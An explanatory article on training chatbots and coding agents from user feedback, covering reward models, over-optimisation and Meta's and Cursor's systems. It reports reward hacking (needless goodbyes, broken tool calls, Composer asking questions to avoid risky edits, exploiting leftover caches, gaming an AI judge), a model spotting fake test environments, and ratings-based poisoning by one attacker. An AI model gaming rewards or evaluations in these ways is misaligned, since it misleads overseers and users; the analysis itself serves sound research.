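The combined method did best because a single odd label may be a mistake, while a person with many odd labels is probably a troll. Removing every label from suspected trolls was too harsh, since even they labelled some messages correctly. The combined method caught 83% of the wrong labels, but only 54% of the labels it removed were wrong.

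None of the methods worked against users who submitted only subtle unsafe messages and labelled them all as safe. These users raised the error rate to 21% without filtering and to 28% with the combined method. The data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages, so the models had nothing to compare them with.

Ju and colleagues also tested the idea on 527 messages from BlenderBot 3's public deployment, which crowdworkers had labelled as good or bad. Considering a user's other messages again helped to identify the bad ones. The sample is small, but it suggests that the result doesn't depend entirely on invented trolls.

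These methods may be harder to apply to preferences. Whether a message is unsafe often has a fairly clear answer, but there is no correct answer to whether a tenant should prefer a short letter or a warm one. A filter that removes people who often disagree with the model's predictions would remove some trolls, but also honest people with unusual tastes. The next version of the model would then fit the majority more closely, and the same people would look more suspicious.

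Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single attacker with an ordinary user's access could lastingly change what a model asserts, using only prompts and ratings. This challenges the assumption that training on preferences affects only a model's tone and style. The model's general abilities did not noticeably decline, so a standard benchmark might not reveal the change.

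The tests used models with seven billion parameters and small sets of simulated feedback, and they don't show that anyone could do this to a commercial chatbot. At a large company, one person's ratings would be a tiny share of the total. Hillel and colleagues doubt that this is enough protection, citing other research in which the number of malicious examples mattered more than their share of the data. They didn't test the method against filters like Meta's, which might remove many of the malicious ratings before training.

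*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) instead tries to calculate a guaranteed limit on the damage an attacker can do, even one who adapts as training proceeds. The paper tests this method on a public set of ratings of chatbot answers, using a reward model that computes a weighted sum of an answer's features. Companies' reward models are far more complex, and it is unclear whether the same kind of guarantee is possible for them.

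## Separate reward models between the choice and the model

After filtering, a company can train the policy on users' choices directly or train a reward model on them first. Meta trained a reward model on the hearts that people leave on answers from its Meta AI chatbot, then used it to train the chatbot. People left more hearts, but the chatbot also started saying goodbye to users who hadn't finished talking.

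### Learning a score from pairs and from single reactions

If the log contains a chosen and a rejected answer to the same prompt, the company can fit the Bradley–Terry formula. For each pair, training tries to make this loss small:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The σ term is the probability that the reward model assigned to the user's choice. Suppose the model scores answer B, the letter with the compliment, 2 points above answer A. If the user picks B, that probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If the user picks A, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13. Training moves the two scores in proportion to the probability the model assigned to the answer the user rejected, so a choice of A moves them about seven times as far as a choice of B.

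A heart has no rejected partner. For such signals, Han and colleagues and Nie and colleagues train a binary classifier, which estimates the chance that a given answer gets the reaction:

loss = −[s log σ(u(x, y)) + (1 − s) log(1 − σ(u(x, y)))]

Here u is the classifier's score, and s is 1 if the user left a heart and 0 otherwise. If the classifier predicts a 10% chance that the user will leave a heart, the loss is 2.30 when they do and 0.11 when they don't.

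Suppose a score is the sum of f(x), which depends only on the conversation, and g(x, y), which also depends on the answer. In a preference pair, both scores include f(x), so it cancels out and the reward model can only improve by learning about the answers. In the classifier's loss, f(x) doesn't cancel, so the classifier can lower its loss just by recognising the types of conversation that get hearts.

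Han and colleagues tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained without pairs. They took a public set of Anthropic's preference pairs, threw away one answer from each at random, and trained a classifier on the rest, labelled as accepted or rejected. Its accuracy on new pairs was only 3% lower than that of a Bradley–Terry model trained on the full pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples. But this test was easier than learning from hearts, which an answer can earn because the conversation was friendly. Every label in the test came from someone comparing two answers to the same prompt, so a friendly conversation couldn't earn an answer a good label.

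### What a company can do with a separate score

Developers can check a separate reward model before they train anything on it. Han and colleagues tested their heart classifier on 5,000 conversations that took place after those in its training data. A random message with a heart scored higher than a random message without one about 85% of the time. Because policies easily learn to exploit a reward for long answers, they also checked how closely the score tracked length and found a correlation of only 0.10. This precaution seems to have worked, since the chatbots they later trained on the score wrote answers within 2% of the original length.

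They then tested whether the score could predict how users would react to a new model. They had ten earlier versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts, then compared the average scores with the changes in the rate of heart reactions that Meta had measured in A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 would make the score useful for spotting a release that users will like less. Han and colleagues recommend using it this way, alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety.

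However, none of those ten versions had been trained to get hearts. A score that predicts hearts well for such models can predict them badly for a model trained to raise the score, because the training will favor answers that the score overrates.

A company can also weight the score relative to other rewards, or freeze the reward model so that every candidate model is judged by the same standard. But a frozen reward model goes out of date. Nie and colleagues trained one on annotators' comparisons up to September 2024, and it correctly predicted 72.5% of the choices in that month's batch but only 57.2% in October's, where chance would give 50%. Retraining with October's data raised the figure to 72.1%. On comparisons that annotators made while chatting with the model, the September version's accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3% over the same month.

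None of this changes what the policy learns from the score. If the reward model gives compliments a high score, the weight update makes compliments more likely, unless staff thought to test for them first.

### Meta's love-reaction experiment

Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, which Meta calls a "love reaction", so a classifier trained on the raw data could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart. Han and colleagues therefore built a training set of one million examples in which 10% had hearts. This inflates the predictions, so a predicted chance of 10% corresponds to roughly 0.1% in live use, and the scores are only useful for comparing answers or models.

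They combined the heart score with scores from two reward models based on annotators' judgments, one for helpfulness and one for safety. They trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, varying only the weight on hearts and keeping helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. At each of about 10,000 steps, the model generated four answers per prompt and trained on the one with the highest combined score, with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

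Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average heart score | 2.21% | 2.60% | 2.93% |
| Live heart rate compared with baseline | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
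| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The moderate version's gain of 9.7% (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 18.7%) amounts to about 97 more hearts per million messages, and the aggressive version's gain of 28% (18.7% to 37.4%) to about 280. Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent, although one user may send dozens, so the real uncertainty is greater. The moderate version's gain could be close to zero, but the aggressive version's gain is much harder to attribute to chance.

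The heart score had risen by 18% and 33%, somewhat more than the live gains, but the differences were within the margin of error. The score still predicted hearts fairly well for models trained to raise it.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, and adding 10 to all of them would shrink the 16% loss to about 2%. The differences in points are more informative. If the scores are on the scale of the formula above, annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the moderate version's about 52% of the time (a gap of 0.07) and to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time (a gap of 0.25). That is a real loss, but most individual answers were probably about as helpful as before.

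The most visible change was in tone, with answers becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

### Where the goodbyes came from

Messages containing "bye" got hearts at twice the average rate in the training data because people often leave a heart as a pleasant conversation ends. The classifier learned only that farewells and hearts occur together.

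Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) call this kind of mistake "causal Goodhart" in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the causal version, a feature such as length correlates with quality because both have a common cause, so a policy that produces more of the feature gets no better. The chatbot could add a farewell to an answer, but this wouldn't make the conversation before it pleasant.

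In one example, the moderate version said goodbye when the user had only greeted it. When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, the aggressive version replied with a new farewell each time. Han and colleagues found these farewells most often with unclear prompts, which makes sense because those prompts contained no request the model could answer.

Selection among four answers can produce an effect this large. If 0.72% of answers contain "bye", the chance that at least one of four does is 2.8%, so one round of always choosing an answer with "bye" when there was one would have reached the aggressive version's rate. Meta ran far more than one round, so something must have limited the increase, perhaps the helpfulness reward or the penalty for moving away from the original model.

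The helpfulness reward may have had little influence on the prompts where it was most needed. Meta gave each of the three rewards its own set of prompts. If only the heart score applied to the heart prompts, the helpfulness reward would not have penalized a needless goodbye there.

Farewells explain only a small part of the rise in hearts. Even if the extra goodbyes kept getting hearts at twice the average rate, they would account for about 2 of the 28 percentage points. The rest must have come from other changes, most likely the warmer tone. The word "bye" was useful mainly because it's easy to count. A model that has become a little too encouraging or asks too few questions is harder to detect with a word search.

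*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy exploited this until training collapsed.

### How far best-of-four moves a model

Picking the best of n answers, as Meta did with n = 4, can make an answer at most n times as likely to be the output. If u is the share of the model's possible answers that rank below a particular answer by reward, that answer becomes n × u^(n−1) times as likely. With n = 4, the best answer becomes four times as likely, a middling one half as likely, and one that ranks above only a quarter of the others one sixteenth as likely.

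Taking the logarithm of this factor and averaging it over the selected answers gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model:

log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 4 this is 1.386 − 0.75 = 0.636. For n = 16 it is 1.84, and for n = 64 it is 3.17. The divergence grows slowly because increasing it by one unit requires nearly three times as many answers.

This formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Researchers had long treated it as exact. If a model has two possible outputs and they are equally likely, the divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69, however many samples the company draws. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice, as with long letters. Beirami and colleagues also showed that the best of n answers, judged by the same reward,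 beats a fresh answer from the original model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 80% for n = 4.

These limits apply to one round of selection. The shift can keep growing if the company trains on the winners and selects again, as Meta did.

### When a higher score means worse answers

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example of over-optimisation, in which raising the reward model's score eventually lowers the true quality. If the outputs are letters to a landlord, the model writes a good letter (true quality 0.9) 49% of the time, an ordinary one (0.6) 49% of the time, and a bad one (0.4), perhaps made up mostly of compliments, 2% of the time. The reward model correctly ranks the good letter above the ordinary one, but it gives its highest score to the bad one.

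The paper uses these numbers to illustrate reinforcement learning, but best-of-n selection leads to the same problem:

| Letters to choose from | Good letter wins | Ordinary letter wins | Bad letter wins | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 86% | 6% | 8% | 0.84 |
| 16 | 72% | under 0.1% | 28% | 0.76 |
| 64 | 27% | under 0.1% | 73% | 0.54 |

When the reward model chooses among four letters, it mostly removes ordinary ones, and quality improves. With 64 letters, there is a 73% chance that at least one is bad. The reward model then picks a bad one, so average quality falls well below its starting level, even though the average score keeps rising. The reward model would probably have passed a test on a random sample of the model's letters, because the kind it gets wrong is so rare.

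Gao and colleagues measured this pattern at OpenAI in 2022. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels, optimised a policy against a proxy, and scored the policy's answers with the gold model.

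The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α sets how fast quality improves at first and β how strongly it then declines. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. Because d is the square root of the divergence, the whole gain is gone at four times the divergence of the peak. If the peak came at a divergence of 2, which takes about 20 samples, losing the whole gain would take roughly 8,000. Reinforcement learning can reach that divergence without anyone choosing such a large number of samples, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced.

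Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it still fitted when they tested it on up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data delayed the decline. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A penalty on divergence from the original model, of the kind Meta used, had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, whether towards better letters or empty compliments.

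Gao and colleagues also calculated the effect of retraining the reward model on fresh feedback along the way. Splitting the same distance into k rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score. Each doubling of the number of rounds therefore adds 0.69βd, so each extra round adds less than the one before. The formula relies on simplifying assumptions, including that α and β stay the same in every round, and they didn't test it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise concludes that retraining slows over-optimisation with diminishing gains.

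*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality with methods that have no separate reward model, such as direct preference optimization. Quality was measured by GPT-4's preferences, and the curve used for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Removing the separate reward model therefore doesn't prevent overoptimization, and it leaves one less component to inspect for it.

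### How much optimisation the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a company should push its policy for a given amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, the gain in true reward can't exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt, and σ here is the spread of true quality among answers. The logarithm appears because M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers. At best, the data reveal the best of those that suit the prompt, and the best of many random draws improves only very slowly as the number of draws grows. The smaller of K and the logarithm sets the limit, so K should grow in step with log M. A policy that moves further than that is relying on differences in score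 that the data can't support.

By this formula, more clicks add little to the highest possible gain. Going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million raises it by only about 40%, because the logarithm roughly doubles.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain, though returns clearly diminish steeply. The result held when they added noise that changed a third of the labels. They haven't yet tested it with human preferences or by training a policy.

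Using several reward models is another defence. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that combining them helps mitigate overoptimization. The idea is that the models are unlikely to all overrate the same answer. But models trained on the same hearts would all have learned to associate farewells with hearts, so they could all score "bye" too highly.

The gold-model experiments all measure the gap between the reward model and the verdicts it imitates, and assume those verdicts are correct. This limitation matters especially when the verdicts are users' choices. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a further gap between people's labels and what people want, and Meta's experiment suggests that this second gap can cause trouble before the first. In the aggressive version, helpfulness had already dropped and the chatbot was saying goodbye for no reason while the live heart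 rate was still climbing, so a chart of hearts alone would have shown no sign of over-optimisation.

### Weights, constraints and ranking

The simplest way to limit a user signal is to give it a low weight. Suppose a company adds up 0.7 times an answer's helpfulness and w times its heart score, and a tenant's request produces these three replies, with invented scores:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Heart score | Total, w = 0.1 | Total, w = 0.3 | Total, w = 0.5 |
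|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, complete letter | 2.0 | 0.5 | **1.45** | 1.55 | 1.65 |
| Warm, nearly complete letter | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.41 | **1.71** | 2.01 |
| "You've got this! Bye!" | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.54 | 1.34 | **2.14** |

A weight of 0.3 gives a reasonable result for these scores, but if the policy found a farewell with a heart score of 8, that reply would win even at 0.3, with a total of 2.54. The weight sets how much helpfulness each point of heart score can offset, so a much less helpful reply can still win if its heart score is high enough. The company can cap the offset by using the predicted probability of a heart as the score, since a probability can't exceed 1.

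Han and colleagues chose the weight by trying several values and looking at the results. They concluded that the moderate version struck a healthy balance and saw no repetitive farewells in it. But its rate of "bye" had nearly tripled, so the low weight reduced the problem without preventing it.

They suggest using a constraint in future, so that the heart score counts only when the helpfulness score is high. With a minimum helpfulness of 1.5, the farewell in the table is excluded however many hearts it would get. The heart score alone then decides among the replies that pass, so the warm letter wins, beating the plain letter, which is more helpful and won at a weight of 0.1.

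*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) sets out the general form of constrained training. The policy maximises its main reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, while the average of each other reward must stay above a threshold:

average r_j(x, y) ≥ b_j

A common way to solve such a problem is to raise the weight on helpfulness during training whenever helpfulness falls below its threshold. A minimum on average helpfulness would do little about the goodbyes, though, because they appeared in fewer than 3% of the aggressive version's answers and good answers elsewhere could easily make up for them. A limit on each answer, as Han and colleagues seem to intend, would fit the problem better. It would also depend heavily on the helpfulness model, which would have to rate a farewell as fine after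 "thanks, that's all" but useless after "hello".

A company can also cap the user signal. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method by Moskovitz and colleagues that does this. The researchers first train policies to maximise the reward and plot the results against a gold model to find the score at which quality peaks. They then train a new policy to reach but not exceed that score. To use this method with hearts, a company would need a trustworthy measure of quality in place of the gold model, and if it had one, it could train on that measure instead.

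The most cautious design uses the signal only to rank finished outputs. The goodbyes would then stop as soon as Meta switched off the ranking, though users would still see too many of them until then. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that picking the best of n outputs can exploit a scorer's mistakes without any learning, and that an exploit can persist without a change to the weights if the company keeps it in a prompt. In one production system, a revised prompt raised an AI judge's pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by using vocabulary the judge scored highly, but the model's precision in identifying defects didn't change.

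### Why Meta's social-chat team relied on annotators

Nie and colleagues, who built Meta's social chatbots, used annotators' preferences as the main reward and users' signals as a supporting one. Their preference models have 70 billion parameters, while most of their user-signal models have eight billion. They explain that users' signals stay noisy even after extensive filtering, whereas the team can control the quality and mix of annotators' comparisons.

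They trained two kinds of preference model on those comparisons. One scores each answer separately, and its scores guide reinforcement learning. The other reads both answers together and predicts which is better. They evaluate new versions with both models, which makes reward hacking easier to notice, because a policy that exploits the first model's mistakes may still do poorly on the second. But both models learned from the same annotators, so neither would reveal a bias that the annotators share.

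Nie and colleagues kept the user-signal models out of direct reinforcement learning because of the biases towards farewells, long answers and certain types of conversation, and because the model's twelfth version failed. They use the predicted chances of a thumbs-up and of the user continuing the conversation only as additional scores in rejection sampling. For each prompt, a model from their pool writes several answers, and the top-scoring one becomes a training example if it passes a minimum score. They say it is an open question how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning.

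Rejection sampling is a form of ranking, but users' reactions still affect the weights because the next version learns to imitate the winning answers. Mistakes in the user-signal model can grow less than in direct reinforcement learning, because that model shares the choice with the preference model and can only choose among answers that existing models have already written. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes new answers after each update, so it can move step by step towards whatever the signal model overrates.

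The protection weakens over many versions. Nie and colleagues rebuild the rejection-sampling data for every new model from recent conversations, and previously selected responses shape the models that write the next candidates. A slight preference for farewells that has little effect in one version could build up over fifteen, as flattery did in the earlier example, unless the annotators' preferences counteract it.

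## Updating in batches or continuously

Meta and Cursor both use the term "online reinforcement learning", Meta for how it trains its social chatbots and Cursor for how it trains Tab, but they mean different things by it.

Meta calls its training "online" because the policy writes new answers as it trains. It writes several answers to each stored prompt, a reward model scores them, and the scores determine how the weights change. This is a batch update that uses fresh samples, since no users take part and whatever the reward model has learned about users' reactions may be weeks or months old. Cursor uses "online" to mean live updates based on users' choices. It deploys a version of Tab, records which suggestions developers accept, updates the weights and deploys the result within hours.

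Some researchers use the word "online" more loosely. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) applies it to repeated rounds in which a developer deploys a model, collects written feedback such as error messages, trains the model on that feedback and deploys it again.

Companies can also train the policy on users' choices directly or go through a reward model, which gives four combinations:

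| | Directly on users' choices | Through a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | An early trial with BlenderBot's thumbs ratings | Meta's social chatbots, Meta AI's heart experiment and probably OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update |
| Live | Cursor's Tab and probably Composer | No known system |

OpenAI hasn't described a reward model for its thumbs ratings, but it needed some way to predict ratings for answers that no user had seen. Composer's place is also uncertain, because Cursor may use a model to judge whether a user's message expresses dissatisfaction. The likely reason for the empty cell is that a reward model is mainly useful for scoring answers that nobody has reacted to, while a live loop trains on answers that users have just seen.

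### Why Tab needs fresh suggestions

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method. Let x be the code and the cursor position, y what Tab does there (which may be to show nothing), and R(x, y) the reward. If J is the policy's average reward, the policy gradient theorem gives the change in the weights that raises J fastest:

∇J = average of [R(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x)]

The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which to move the weights to make y more likely. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward then measures how good y was. A positive reward makes y more likely and a negative one less likely. Cursor can compute this direction from the model and read the reward from its logs, so it doesn't need to know why a developer pressed Tab.

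The average has to cover the outputs the current policy would produce, in the same proportions. Suppose Tab can make one of two suggestions at some point in the code. Developers accept suggestion A 40% of the time and suggestion B 90% of the time, so under the simplified reward from earlier, the average reward is 0.15 for A and 0.65 for B. An older version of Tab suggested A 90% of the time, while the current version suggests each half the time.

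| 100 logged suggestions | Total reward for A | Total reward for B | The update favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the current version | 50 × 0.15 = 7.5 | 50 × 0.65 = 32.5 | B |
| From the older version | 90 × 0.15 = 13.5 | 10 × 0.65 = 6.5 | A |

The older log pushes Tab towards the worse suggestion because it contains so many examples of it.

Jain's conclusion that Cursor needs to deploy each new version to get usable data is a little too strong, since there are ways to correct for old data. One is to multiply each reward by an importance weight, the output's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. In the example, A's weight is 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and B's is 0.5/0.1, or 5. The totals become 7.5 and 32.5, the same as with fresh data. But each of the ten examples of B now counts five times, so a couple of unlucky rejections can distort the update. If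 the old version had never suggested B, no weight could make up for the missing data. As Lambert describes, proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method, limits the effect of extreme weights, which keeps updates stable but makes the correction less exact.

Another remedy is to subtract the average reward from every reward, which reduces noise. The average reward in the older log is 0.2, so A's total becomes −4.5 and B's becomes 4.5. The update now favours B, but it is only about a third as large as it would be with fresh data. Learning from old data is therefore slower and noisier, but still possible.

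Live updates are also noisy because some prompts are easier than others. When a company trains on stored prompts, it can remove this effect by generating several answers to each prompt and comparing their scores. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes Cursor doing this in simulated coding sessions. In the editor, a developer sees only one suggestion, so Cursor can't find out how they would have reacted to others.

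*A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an imitation of Tab's loop by the team behind RLinf, a reinforcement learning framework. Their editor plugin counts a suggestion as accepted if the user presses the Tab key, and as rejected if the user does something else or waits ten seconds. Because there was only one response per request, the team couldn't use a method that compares groups of answers, so they chose a form of PPO.

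The team also lacked enough users, so it had a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, rate the suggestions from 0 to 10. The average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 4.5 to 6.9, slightly above that of a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. This shows that the software works and that the small model learned to write code that DeepSeek-V3.1 rates highly, but it is little evidence about whether developers would accept more of the model's suggestions.

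### Tab's results

In September 2025, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of Tab and collect the data for the next training step. That allows 12 to 16 steps a day. At 400 million requests a day, each step covers about 25 to 33 million requests, although many produce no visible suggestion.

Jain reports that the resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and has a 28% higher accept rate. If the second figure is a relative increase, the two nearly cancel out:

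0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01

Developers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before. Suppose the old model showed 100 suggestions and developers accepted 30. The new one would show 79, of which they would accept about 30 and reject 49, down from 70. On these numbers, Tab improved only by becoming less distracting, which is what Cursor designed the reward to achieve.

These are Cursor's own figures, and Jain gives no margin of error, no starting accept rate and no measure of the code itself. An accept rate can also rise because suggestions have become shorter or more obvious. Cursor's real reward takes size into account, which should limit this, but the two published figures don't show whether it did.

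### Composer every five hours

Jackson and colleagues describe the same method for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, where a cycle takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards and calculates new weights. It then tests the new version on several sets of tasks, including CursorBench, its own collection of coding tasks, and releases it to users if there are no significant regressions.

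Jackson and colleagues say that training needs large batches because the reward is noisy, which explains the billions of tokens. They want the data to come from the current version of the model, or one very close to it, because old data make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, Cursor measured these changes:

| Measure | Change |
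|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

The two user measures changed only slightly. If 10% of users sent a dissatisfied follow-up before, and the change is relative, 9.7% would do so afterwards, or three fewer per thousand. Cursor again gives no sample size or margin of error. Latency also fell, which makes both user measures harder to interpret, because people may complain less just because they wait less.

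### Questions in place of edits

Composer learned from Cursor's reward to make broken tool calls, and also to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written.

A clarifying question is often the right response to a vague request, but users rarely rewarded a chatbot for asking one, so Meta's thumbs-up data had the opposite bias. Neither signal based the reward on whether the question was useful.

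Jackson and colleagues report that, because of a quirk in the reward, Composer's incentive to ask instead of editing never reversed, and its editing rate fell steeply without intervention. If the penalty for a removed edit had simply equaled the reward for a surviving one, Composer would have asked when an edit had less than an even chance of surviving and kept making the safer edits.

They don't explain the quirk, but a simple reward could produce it. Suppose Cursor scored each edit against the average edit and gave questions a score of zero. Suppose also that Composer made five equally common kinds of edit, which survived 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of the time. The average is 70%, so the last two kinds score below zero and Composer replaces them with questions. The average of the remaining edits is now 80%, which puts the 70% kind below zero. Once Composer replaces that too, the average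 rises to 85%, and it drops the 80% kind as well. It then makes only the safest edits and asks a question about everything else.

Cursor noticed the decline because it was monitoring how often Composer edited code, and it changed the reward. Without that monitoring, the published measures could have been misleading. In the constructed example, the share of edits that survive rises from 70% to 90% while Composer does less of the work. Dissatisfied follow-ups might also fall, at least for a while, because a user who answers a question isn't complaining about an edit. Nothing suggests that this effect produced the gains Cursor reported, but the possibility is a reason to publish the editing rate next to them.

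### Whether real users expose reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since any flaw in how Cursor collects data or computes rewards can become a way to raise its score. But they argue that cheating is harder to hide. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and won't tolerate cheating, so each attempted hack helps reveal a flaw to fix.

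They add that raising the reward must improve the model if the reward truly captures what users want. This is true by definition, but it assumes there is no reward hacking, which happens when the reward doesn't capture what users want.

A user exposes a hack only if they notice the fault and react to it, and Cursor records the reaction and turns it into a lower reward. With both of Composer's faults, the last step failed. Users whose tasks ended in a broken tool call probably noticed, but Cursor was discarding those examples. Users who were asked too many questions may have been annoyed, but the reward didn't penalize questions. The account credits Cursor's monitoring with discovering this second fault and doesn't mention complaints.

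Other faults don't show up in users' immediate feedback. If Composer writes a login page that works but has a security hole, the developer keeps the code and the edit counts as a success. The hole may not be discovered until a year later, when someone else is maintaining the code and Composer has been through hundreds of versions. A user annoyed enough to switch to another editor sends no follow-up. Some faults, like the compliment in answer B, please the people they affect, and a live loop would reinforce these faster than a batch loop.

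The argument is stronger for crude cheating. Jackson and colleagues mention a model that splits code into absurdly small functions to score well on a measure of complexity. A developer who has to read that code will probably delete it or complain. Live training also removes a type of hack that simulations create. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes training tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature that had been deleted from a codebase. In one, it found a leftover cache from a Python type-checker and worked out the deleted function's signature from it. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing interface. These were shortcuts only because someone had hidden the answer, and in a real project the same methods could be what the developer needs.

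Another weakness of simulations is that the model can sometimes figure out that it is running in a fake environment, as Cursor's Federico Cassano says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. If it does, its good behaviour there may not carry over to real sessions. Training on real sessions avoids this problem. However, developers can catch cheating in a simulation without any users, as Cursor did when it found the Composer 2.5 shortcuts with automated monitoring tools.

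### Meta's monthly versions

Meta updated its social chatbots far more slowly. Nie and colleagues produced 15 versions, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight between August 2024 and April 2025, or roughly one a month. They tested each of those eight against the version then in use in seven-day A/B tests, typically giving each version 10% of the traffic.

They measured engagement breadth, the average share of the test's evaluation periods in which a user was active, and engagement depth, the average amount of activity among users who were active at all. Seven of the eight versions improved on both. The eleventh raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%, while the twelfth left breadth almost unchanged and lowered depth by 2.9%.

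Nie and colleagues tested how much the age of the data matters by training two models from the same starting point with reinforcement learning. One was trained on prompts from conversations with the latest version, and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, the model trained on recent prompts had 10.6% higher depth and 1.6% higher breadth.

Both models wrote new answers during training, so the difference lay in the conversations leading up to those answers. A prompt for a social chatbot includes the earlier turns, and an old prompt contains messages that the current version would no longer write. If earlier versions used more emojis, training on their conversations teaches the model to continue emoji-filled chats that it would rarely start itself.

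Nie and colleagues draw this conclusion too, but recent prompts also come from recent users. New characters may have become popular, or people may have started asking for other things. To separate the two explanations, Meta could have the current model continue conversations from old opening messages and train on the result. The paper also gives no margin of error for the comparison. Still, the reward model's accuracy on annotators' choices dropped sharply within a month, which is further evidence that old data lose value quickly in this product.

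### Offline and online methods

Researchers call a training method "offline" if it uses a fixed set of answers and "online" if it generates new answers during training. Meta uses "online" in this sense. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on stored preference pairs, was designed as an offline method.

A 2024 comparison by Tang and colleagues, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, found that online methods produced better answers than offline methods for the same distance from the original model. They tested whether the offline data were too narrow or too poor, but neither convincingly explained the gap, and larger policies didn't close it. Policies trained offline were better than those trained online at telling which of two answers was preferred, but worse at writing good answers.

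For Meta's social chatbots, Nie and colleagues use offline DPO for small, urgent fixes to safety or style, and rely mainly on online reinforcement learning to raise engagement. They also compared two online methods. Online DPO makes preference pairs from the model's new answers, while group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses the scores of all the answers to a prompt. GRPO gave 1.5% higher engagement breadth, probably because a pair records only which answer won, while the scores also show by how much.

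None of this is evidence for live updates, because a reward model judged the new answers both in Meta's training and in the methods that Tang and colleagues compared. A company can therefore get the benefit of fresh answers without releasing the versions that produce them, unless the reward has to come from users' reactions to those versions.

### Speed against review

A slow loop gives a company time to examine each version. Meta could watch users for a week before deciding on a release, long enough to notice if they came back less often. Cursor can't learn within a five-hour cycle whether an edit will still be in the code next week. It can check an old version's results later, but by then it will have released many more.

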